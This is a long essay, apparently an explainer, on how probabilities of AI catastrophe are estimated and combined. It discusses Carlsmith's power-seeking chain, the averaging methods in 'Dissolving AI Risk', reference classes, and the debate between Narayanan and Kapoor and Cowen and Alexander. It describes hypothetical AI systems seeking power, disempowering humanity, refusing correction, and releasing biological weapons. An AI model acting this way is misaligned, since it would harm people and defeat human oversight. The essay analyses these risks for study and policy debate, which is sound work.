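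| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, called it "highly-unstable", and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the steps, but small increases could produce a change of that size. Raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, would double the product.

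Carlsmith acknowledged weaknesses in the method. People may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had happened. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, which lowers the product further as the number of steps grows. Catastrophe could also happen even if a step were false. For example, someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore regarded the product of the probabilities as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070.

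The product is a lower bound only if the probabilities of the steps are right. If they are too high, the product can be too high as well. Carlsmith thought his might be, because the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discussed it with already worried about AI.

A panel of superforecasters went through the same six steps in 2023. Multiplying their median answers to the separate steps gives about 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole chain was 1%, about five times as high.

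### The "Dissolving AI Risk" argument

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses a similar model to argue that people interested in AI safety overestimate the danger. It was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction. The essay's headline figure is a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, if someone builds AGI.

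The argument starts from the fact that people are unsure about each step. Take a chain of two independent steps, where each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are four equally likely cases:

- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

The mean of the four products is 25%, but the median is 9%. Three of the four cases are well below the mean because one low step makes the whole chain unlikely. A high step can't make up for it, since multiplying by even 100% doesn't raise a product. With six uncertain steps, at least one is more likely to be low, so low-risk worlds are even more common.

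The essay applies this to AI using its own survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. A simulation picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of the runs. The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of odds across all the runs, and the arithmetic mean across the same runs was about 9.6%.

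Readers objected that the simulation randomly mixes answers from different respondents. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to align probably also thinks it will be easy to contain, but the simulation can combine an optimist's answer on one step with a pessimist's answer on the next. To check the effect of this, the author multiplied each respondent's own six answers together. With that check included, the survey produces at least six different figures.

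| How to combine the answers | Risk if someone builds AGI |
|---|---|
| Average the respondents' direct estimates of the total risk | 23.2% |
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own steps, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply randomly mixed steps, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.6% |
| Multiply each respondent's own steps, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
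| Multiply randomly mixed steps, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers cuts the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.6%. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean has a much larger effect, dividing the figure by six or more whether or not the answers are mixed. Most of the "dissolving" therefore comes from the choice of average, which is the last step of the calculation.

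The arithmetic mean is the right summary for a decision based on expected value. If someone repeatedly drew one of the four cases above at random and ran the risk it describes, catastrophe would follow 25% of the time. Someone who used 9% instead would reject precautions that were worth taking. They would probably face a low risk, but the one-in-four chance of facing an 81% risk accounts for most of the expected harm.

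The two-step example also shows how much correlation can matter. If the steps are always both low or both high, the product is 1% half the time and 81% the other half, so the mean rises from 25% to 41%. If one is always low when the other is high, the product is always 9%. Each step's probability averages 50% in all three cases, but the overall risk is 9%, 25% or 41%, depending on the correlation.

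The method works much better on the problem it came from, which is why we see no alien civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. In a simplified example from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) multiplied nine unknown factors to get the probability of intelligent life at each star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a probability of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, we should then expect about 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is practically zero. When Sandberg and colleagues let the factors vary across their ranges, the galaxy was empty about 21% of the time.

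That large change depends on having 100 billion stars that share the same unknown factors. If one factor is tiny, it is tiny everywhere, and the whole galaxy can be empty. For any single star, the probability of life is one in a billion on either method, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. The question of an AI catastrophe concerns one world, as the single-star question concerns one star, so uncertainty about the steps is not by itself a reason to lower the probability.

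*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* makes the good point that it could be worth paying a lot for research into whether we are in a low-risk or a high-risk world, because different policies might suit each. In the two-step example, learning that one step is 10% would lower the overall risk from 25% to 5%, and learning that it is 90% would raise it to 45%. The essay also says that most precautions worth their cost before its analysis would still be worth it afterwards.

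### Adding steps and adding paths

Someone can lower an estimate without any new evidence about AI, just by describing the same path in more detail. Suppose they divide a step with a 50% probability into five smaller ones. The smaller steps must average about 87% for their combined probability to stay at 50%. A cautious person who gives each one 80% ends up with 33%.

People worried about AI risk can use the same trick in reverse, by saying that humanity survives only if researchers solve alignment, every major company uses the solution, nobody steals a dangerous model, governments enforce the rules, and all this continues for decades. If each condition has an 80% probability, survival also comes to 33%, so the risk is 67%. Carlsmith tried to guard against these effects by restating the argument with fewer steps and by giving versions framed in terms of things going well. This is a useful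 check, but he also warned that a short argument can hide how many conditions its conclusion depends on.

A single chain can leave out real danger, because there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a model with two paths. Both require transformative AI to arrive (p₁) and to take over (p₂). Doom then follows if the AI is misaligned (p₃), or if it is well aligned but won't accept correction (p₄):

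p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the misaligned path contributes 12.5% and the other 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. We can add the two because they can't both happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly includes a separate term for permanent disempowerment that happens gradually, without the sudden catastrophe in its main model. Anyone who drops such a term is assuming that its probability is zero.

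A long list of paths can exaggerate the risk. Ten paths with a 2% chance each add up to 20% if no two can happen together, and about 18% if they are independent. If all ten depend on the same failure and would happen together, the total is 2%. People may also find it hard to assign a vivid story a probability below 1% or 2%, however many stories are on the list.

### What to publish with a summary figure

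*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), so readers can't assume that two figures were calculated the same way. Besides the outcome, deadline and condition, anyone who publishes a pooled estimate should say which average they used, how many people answered and how they chose them. They should also give the spread, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, and explain how they handled zeros and outliers. For a multi-step model, readers need the probability of each step, the assumptions about correlation, and a list of the paths it leaves out. It also helps to ask people directly for the overall probability and publish it beside the product of the steps.

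Reporting the individual answers is better still, because readers can then calculate whichever average suits their purpose. With only three forecasters, "0.01%, 1% and 30%" is hardly longer than "10.3%" and makes their disagreement clear.

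## Whether any estimate can be justified: reference classes, models and track records

Every method of averaging takes the individual estimates as given. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has good grounds for any of those estimates, so combining them can't help. Their argument has four steps:

1. A government that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
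2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases (induction), by calculating it from a trusted model (deduction), or by pointing to a record of accurate forecasts.
3. None of these works for human extinction caused by AI.
4. Governments should therefore not base policy on estimates of its probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think explaining a policy matters most when it places a heavy burden on people and some bear more of it than others. Their example is a restriction on openly released AI models, which would make people who benefit from those models give them up because of a speculative danger. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies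 using them.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can have credences about one-off events, and call their objection empirical. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. A policymaker needs a reason to adopt someone else's credence. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, similarly argues that treating a patient's probability as a credence doesn't settle which facts about the patient should determine it.

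### Counting similar cases

A reference class is the set of past cases used to get a base rate for a new case. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. It could count deaths among past customers of her age, of her weight, or with her medical condition, and each group would give a different rate. Making the group more like Alice doesn't help, because the only person exactly like her is Alice, which leaves no past cases to count.

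This is the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert, who use the insurance example in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), say it arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the classes give different frequencies. They adapt this definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, including the one that treats probability as credence. Accepting any consistent set of credences avoids the problem but gives no guidance about what to believe. If credences have to fit the evidence, people still have to decide which class counts as the evidence.

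The essay *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives two reference classes for AI. The first is major inventions. People have made about a hundred since agriculture and none of them killed humanity, so the essay puts the base rate at about 0%. The second is species that gave rise to a more intelligent successor. This has happened about a dozen times, and according to the essay the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, a base rate of about 100%.

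A standard formula called the rule of succession gives less extreme figures. If an event happened in k out of n past cases, the probability that it happens in the next one is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula assumes that, before we see any cases, every underlying frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In effect it adds two imaginary cases, one where the event happened and one where it didn't, so a run of identical results never leads to complete certainty.

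A third reference class is mammal species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites fossil estimates as high as 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, meaning 1.8 extinctions a year among a million species.

| Reference class | Past record | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 0 of 100 killed humanity | 1/102, or about 1% |
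| More intelligent successor species | 12 of 12 displaced their predecessor | 13/14, or about 93% |
| Mammal species | Up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years | About 0.018% per century |

The highest figure is more than 5,000 times the lowest, and each is also unreliable taken alone. With no extinctions in the record, the rule of succession gives 1/(n + 2), so the estimate depends entirely on n, the number of inventions someone chooses to count. Ten inventions would give 8%, and a thousand would give 0.1%. The record would also contain no extinctions however dangerous the inventions had been, because nobody would be left to record one.

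The 93% estimate has different weaknesses. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say only that our lineage "likely" drove some related species to extinction, a much weaker claim than twelve out of twelve. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, so even if successors always win, we can't infer what will happen by 2100. And no early human species designed its successor or had a chance to test it first.

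One reason to prefer a reference class is that its members share whatever would cause the outcome. If advanced AI would be dangerous because it could outcompete people, successor species share that ability and are a better comparison than the plough. If AI will remain a tool that people direct, the plough is the better comparison. But much of the disagreement is about whether AI will remain a tool, so people have to answer much of the original question before they can choose the class.

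The mammal base rate does worst on this test. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues explain why in their own estimate, which uses humans' survival for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower than 1 in 14,000 per year. They also checked whether survivorship bias could distort the estimate and concluded that a large bias was implausible.

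However, this limit only covers dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it gives no assurance about new ones, such as nuclear weapons and artificial general intelligence. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, which is more than four times the natural limit and would have been missed by an estimate based on mammal extinction rates.

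Another way to choose between reference classes is to see which one predicts better. Roth and Tolbert show that this works when people make many predictions. Suppose two models give very different chances of readmission for thousands of hospital patients. The hospital can look at the patients on whom the models disagree and count how many are readmitted. At least one model must be wrong about that group, and statisticians can use the count to correct it. They can't do this for a single patient, or for a one-time event such as extinction.

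Someone could avoid choosing by giving each class a weight. If w is the weight on successor species and the rest goes to inventions, then

P = w × 93% + (1 − w) × 1%

A weight of 1% gives a probability of about 2%, a weight of 10% gives about 10%, and a weight of 50% gives 47%. Two people with different estimates can at least see that they disagree about the weight, but they have nothing to count that would settle what it should be. People on LessWrong call arguing back and forth with rival reference classes "reference class tennis" and recommend against it.

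Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the difficulty of choosing a reference class is a matter of degree. Even car accidents have no uniquely correct class, but the choice might change an insurer's estimate by only 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction much harder still and say the proposed classes provide no information about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. That seems too strong, since a history of one species displacing another is some reason to take the possibility seriously, even though it doesn't give a percentage that a sceptic would have to accept.

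### Calculating the risk from a model

Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, although this has never happened. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises and extend the pattern to larger asteroids. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture worldwide. The method works because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process.

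Extending a pattern is much less reliable when people are involved. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks became steadily rarer as the death toll rose. Extending the trend line until the toll included everyone gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data covered about three orders of magnitude in deaths and the line had to continue for another seven. A very slight downward curve in the line could have made the estimate a thousand times smaller.

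A comparable model of AI risk would need a measurable quantity that corresponds to the asteroid's size, perhaps a system's capabilities. It would need a tested relationship between that quantity and harm, and a reason to think the relationship would still hold for systems far more capable than any that exist. It would also have to predict how companies and governments respond. Some researchers have estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI by assuming that it equals the brain's, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this doesn't address loss of control. Carlsmith's six-step model does address it, and multiplying the six probabilities is valid, but each one is still a personal judgment.

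A further difficulty, raised by a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that AI risk has no baseline without human intervention. Scientists can calculate the asteroid risk assuming nobody tries to deflect one, then ask how much deflection would help. But AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies already try to make their products controllable so that people will buy them. Policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and they can't learn that from a single p(doom).

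Even a good model could be wrong, and this matters most when the probability it gives is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That is really the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

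P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs is then one in a million, so the report's figure of one in a billion adds almost nothing to the total risk.

Serious flaws in scientific work are more common than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York that put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Two researchers found a gap in the argument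 after the collider had been running for five years. In this case, the corrected estimate was lower.

We can apply the formula to AI. Suppose a sceptic argues that the risk of extinction is one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The total risk is then about 0.1%, a thousand times the original figure. The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the risk at 99.99%, but there is a 10% chance that it is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5%, the total falls to about 90.5% and the chance of survival rises from 0.01% to 9.5%.

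This applies to the result of an argument, but not necessarily to a person's credence. Thorstad's one in five million and Yampolskiy's 99.99% may already allow for the chance that they are wrong. It is also easy to overcorrect. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and humbly gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

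Narayanan and Kapoor make good use of model error in their own argument. No model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, or how great the risk would be if it were. People have to estimate both numbers by judgment, so even with a better model of AI, part of the final estimate would lack a deductive basis.

### Relying on a forecaster's record

If people have been right before, we often trust their judgments even when they can't fully explain them. A good record might justify a forecast of extinction in the same way, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill on ordinary questions carries over. We wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we couldn't tell from even a very long record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

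A forecaster's Brier score on a yes-or-no question is (f − y)², where f is the probability they gave and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe, but exaggerating a very small risk barely worsens their scores. Someone who gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.0001. Someone who gives 60% to an ordinary event that doesn't happen gets 0.36, which is 3,600 times as high.

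Narayanan and Kapoor compare two imaginary forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below a minimum, ε, of 1%. F is better by design, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F's record to show it.

- G is wrong only about events with a true probability below ε, which is a fraction ε of the total.
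- On those events, F's average advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule.
- Across all events, the advantage is therefore roughly ε² or ε³, which is 0.0001 or 0.000001.
- Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of N scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which has to be smaller than F's advantage before anyone can see it.

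This requires N to be about 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier rule. If ε is 0.01, the logarithmic rule needs about a hundred million forecasts and the Brier rule about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic exaggeration of small risks is "empirically undetectable".

That conclusion depends on F and G answering different questions, as they do in the thought experiment. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck affects both scores equally and cancels out when we compare them. The number of questions needed then falls to roughly 10/ε², or about 100,000, under either rule. If we use only the questions where F gives a probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. G's probabilities for those thousand events would add up to around ten, when the true average is five.

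A large forecasting project could manage a thousand questions, but much smaller probabilities are harder to check. Telling one in a million from one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent questions about such unlikely events, with none of the events happening. Even a forecaster who passed such a test on earthquakes and election upsets might have no special skill at forecasting extinction. The shortage of comparable events is therefore a better objection than the number of questions needed to score a forecaster.

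Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic rule encourages people to err on the high side, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. They argue more precisely in a footnote that an unsure forecaster does best by reporting the mean of their range of estimates, even though the median might be closer to what they believe. As with pooled estimates, though, a decision based on expected value needs the mean.

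Another problem is that forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a workaround. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and pay more to those who come closer. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get near the truth, the best strategy is to do the same. The 2022 tournament used this incentive for its long-range questions.

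People rewarded for agreeing might coordinate on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever answer two of them choose, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. They will all work hard if everyone knows that at least one of them always does, and if they all expect hard work to lead to the same number.

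Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. People who predicted each other's forecasts were as accurate as people whose scores depended on what happened, and both groups beat a control group with no incentive to be accurate. In another study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 US policies by their effect on Covid deaths, and the researchers say the recommendations look good in hindsight.

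Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the necessary conditions hold for extinction from AI. Months of research and argument in 2022 changed few people's minds, so hard work doesn't seem to lead everyone to the same number. Future participants who want the prize could also start from the superforecasters' published median of 0.38% and adjust it slightly, and if everyone did this, they would agree without having learned anything. The method's developers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, are also cautious about its reach. They argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such methods would be worth having even if they only improved forecasts one to five years ahead.

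### How the short-range AI forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported how 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had turned out. Both groups, especially the superforecasters, had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

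| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. They wrote that if we trust any of the tournament's risk estimates, we should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because past research had found trained forecasters to be more accurate than specialists. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and on AI progress the experts did better. However, the four results aren't independent, because someone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong about all of them for the same reason.

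The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk, so the short-range results don't show that the experts' 3% estimate of extinction is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't simply biased against progress. For example, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million.

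More worried forecasters have done well on some questions about AI. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed predictions for 2025 by 421 people. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human job would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group's median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine learning research, but on cybersecurity they forecast 62% and the actual figure was 82%.

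They did worse on AI's effects outside these tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, which they had given only a 30% chance of happening. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

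This is useful evidence about who understands the near future of AI, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which depends on what happens after systems become far more capable and on how people respond. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects because forecasters can build up a track record on them. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

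### Whether policy can use a weak estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no published estimate of extinction risk has a basis a sceptic would have to accept, but it doesn't follow that policymakers would do better without estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to use rough and contested judgments, and can't avoid it when doing nothing is also a choice. Still, the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, which is better evidence than anyone has about superintelligence.

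A product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, defending probabilities even for events with no clear reference class. The reply's example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During the same weeks, news outlets published articles saying Russia probably or definitely would not invade. The changing forecast summarised the evidence better than conflicting articles could.

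The Ukraine example shows that a probability for a unique event can be useful. But the evidence on Ukraine was changing week by week, and the outcome was soon known. Narayanan and Kapoor object that little evidence arrives that could change people's estimates of extinction from AI, so those estimates mostly reflect what people already believed.

The reply's other main argument is that numbers make disagreements clearer than words like "negligible". In its example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%. These estimates show that the two disagree about the next few years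 as well as about extinction.

The first person's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction afterwards, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate. They must either raise that estimate or admit that the attack would worry them less than they said. Nobody could have found the contradiction if this person had only called the risk "very unlikely". So probabilities can improve people's reasoning even when nobody can show that they are accurate.

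This doesn't answer the point about legitimacy, because consistent numbers could still be baseless. But the principle is hard to apply as strictly as Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion requires. Governments regularly restrict people because of disputed judgments about events with few precedents, such as whether a hostile country will attack or how a new disease will spread. They can explain their evidence and reasoning without proving that a particular percentage is correct. A government could try to do the same for AI, and people could then judge whether its reasons justified the restriction it proposed.

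Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. This is itself a prediction about how a policy would change the probability of the same unprecedented event, and they promise to defend it in a later essay. They think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom, but even if they are right, their claim that restrictions would make things worse needs evidence too.

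## Inferring safety or danger from not knowing

If nobody can justify a probability of AI disaster to a sceptic, the modest conclusion is that we don't know how dangerous AI is. Many people go further and infer from this ignorance that AI will be fine, that the odds are even, or that disaster is almost certain. Each of these conclusions needs another premise about AI, and that premise is usually what people should be arguing about.

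### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. The press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have it. He therefore responds to predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".

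Cowen also explains why thoughtful people end up worried. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easier to tell a story in which everything collapses than one in which everything holds together. He expects people to become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, whether or not the pessimism is correct.

Cowen thinks the American dominance and slow technological change that most living Americans have always known are ending, with or without AI. Someone might object that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, but he replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. Since the uncertainty is coming anyway, he argues, people should at least get some benefit from it, and AI offers more intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. He concludes that "we should take the plunge,"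 though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

The strongest form of this argument is about what to do, and it doesn't require AI to be safe. If every option is equally unpredictable and one has clear benefits, people should choose that one. The weak point is the assumption that the options are equally unpredictable. Even if the old stability is over, people could still develop AI faster or slower, with more or fewer safeguards, and the risks might differ. Cowen dismisses the slower options by making predictions of his own, for example that no international cooperation is available. In summer 2026, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered, "Not much." He may be right, but these are forecasts about the medium-term course of a radical technology, and he had said that no one is good at making those.

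The 2023 project that brought sceptics and worried experts together offers some evidence that long argument doesn't make people more pessimistic. Over eight weeks of argument, the sceptics' median estimate barely moved and the worried group's fell. However, the groups were small, and most members already had settled views.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that a situation is completely uncertain and therefore will be fine. Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's text and considers three candidates, using the hypothetical example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

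The first candidate is that almost nothing kills humanity, so the base rate is very low, and uncertain evidence is too weak to move us far from it. This reasoning is good if the base rate is sound. Suppose the base rate is one in 1,000, and our evidence is twice as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. The probability then rises only to about two in 1,000. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and the rate for AI is low if we go by past inventions and high if we go by successor species. Someone who uses the low rate claims to know that AI belongs with the inventions.

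Cowen may instead regard extinction as just one of many equally distant futures. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists, traders who need uranium, or long dead. If the list has 100 entries and only one is "the aliens kill all humans", the danger seems to be 1%, and a more inventive person could halve that estimate by adding another hundred. Alexander objects that the entries are neither equally specific nor equally likely.

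Another problem with Cowen's version is that many different stories could end in extinction. If 30 of 100 equally likely stories end with everyone dead, each story has a probability of 1%, but extinction has a probability of 30%. Likewise, a good future can be likely even though every specific good future is unlikely.

People make a similar mistake when they judge the danger by one vivid story. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with an ending from *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Any story that detailed is very unlikely to come true, but Alexander's probability of extinction, which Pinker puts at between one in five and one in three, also includes every other way extinction might happen.

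The last candidate is to treat the probability as zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander recalls doctors who found no studies of whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and reassured the public that there was no evidence it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't. A search that finds no evidence for a claim lowers its probability only if the search would have been likely to find some had the claim been true. Alexander accepts that an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, but only because most things don't, which is again an appeal to a base rate.

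Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who never wrote that everything would be fine. But Cowen called extinction a "distant possibility", and Alexander reasonably asks whether that means 33%, 5% or 1%. Cowen also said, in an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, that he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world, which someone who put the probability at 30% could also say.

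### From "nobody knows" to 50%

Alexander argues that if you are totally uncertain whether "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone with a different number must present a specific case for it. This also applies to his own figure of 33%, which he supports in that essay mainly by saying that he has thought about the question a lot.

The 50% comes from the principle of insufficient reason, also called the principle of indifference. If exactly one of n possibilities must be true, and you have no reason to favour any of them, the principle gives each a probability of

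1/n

The result again depends on how people list the possibilities. Alexander and his imagined opponent apply the same rule to lists of different lengths, so extinction gets 1/2 on a two-item list and 1/100 on a list of a hundred futures. Alexander rejects the longer list because its items aren't equally likely, but he gives no reason to think the items on the two-item list are.

Giving 50% to every uncertain claim also produces contradictions. Someone who doesn't know whether AI, a virus or a nuclear war will be the main cause of human extinction this century would have to give each a 50% chance. These add up to 150%, although at most one can be the main cause. Giving 50% to both extinction by 2050 and extinction by 2100 leaves no chance of extinction between those dates.

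Listing the possibilities more carefully doesn't always help, because a risk can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose we treat every value of the risk over the whole century as equally likely. The overall probability of extinction is then 50%. Now suppose we treat every value of the annual risk, r, as equally likely instead, and assume that r stays the same each year. The probability of surviving 100 years is

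∫₀¹ (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ dr = 1/101

which is about 1%, so the probability of extinction is 99%. Nobody has learned anything about AI between the two calculations.

The principle works for a fair die because the faces are alike in ways people can check. Extinction and survival are not alike in this way, so Alexander is right that total ignorance can't justify Cowen's "pretty unlikely", but it can't justify 50% either.

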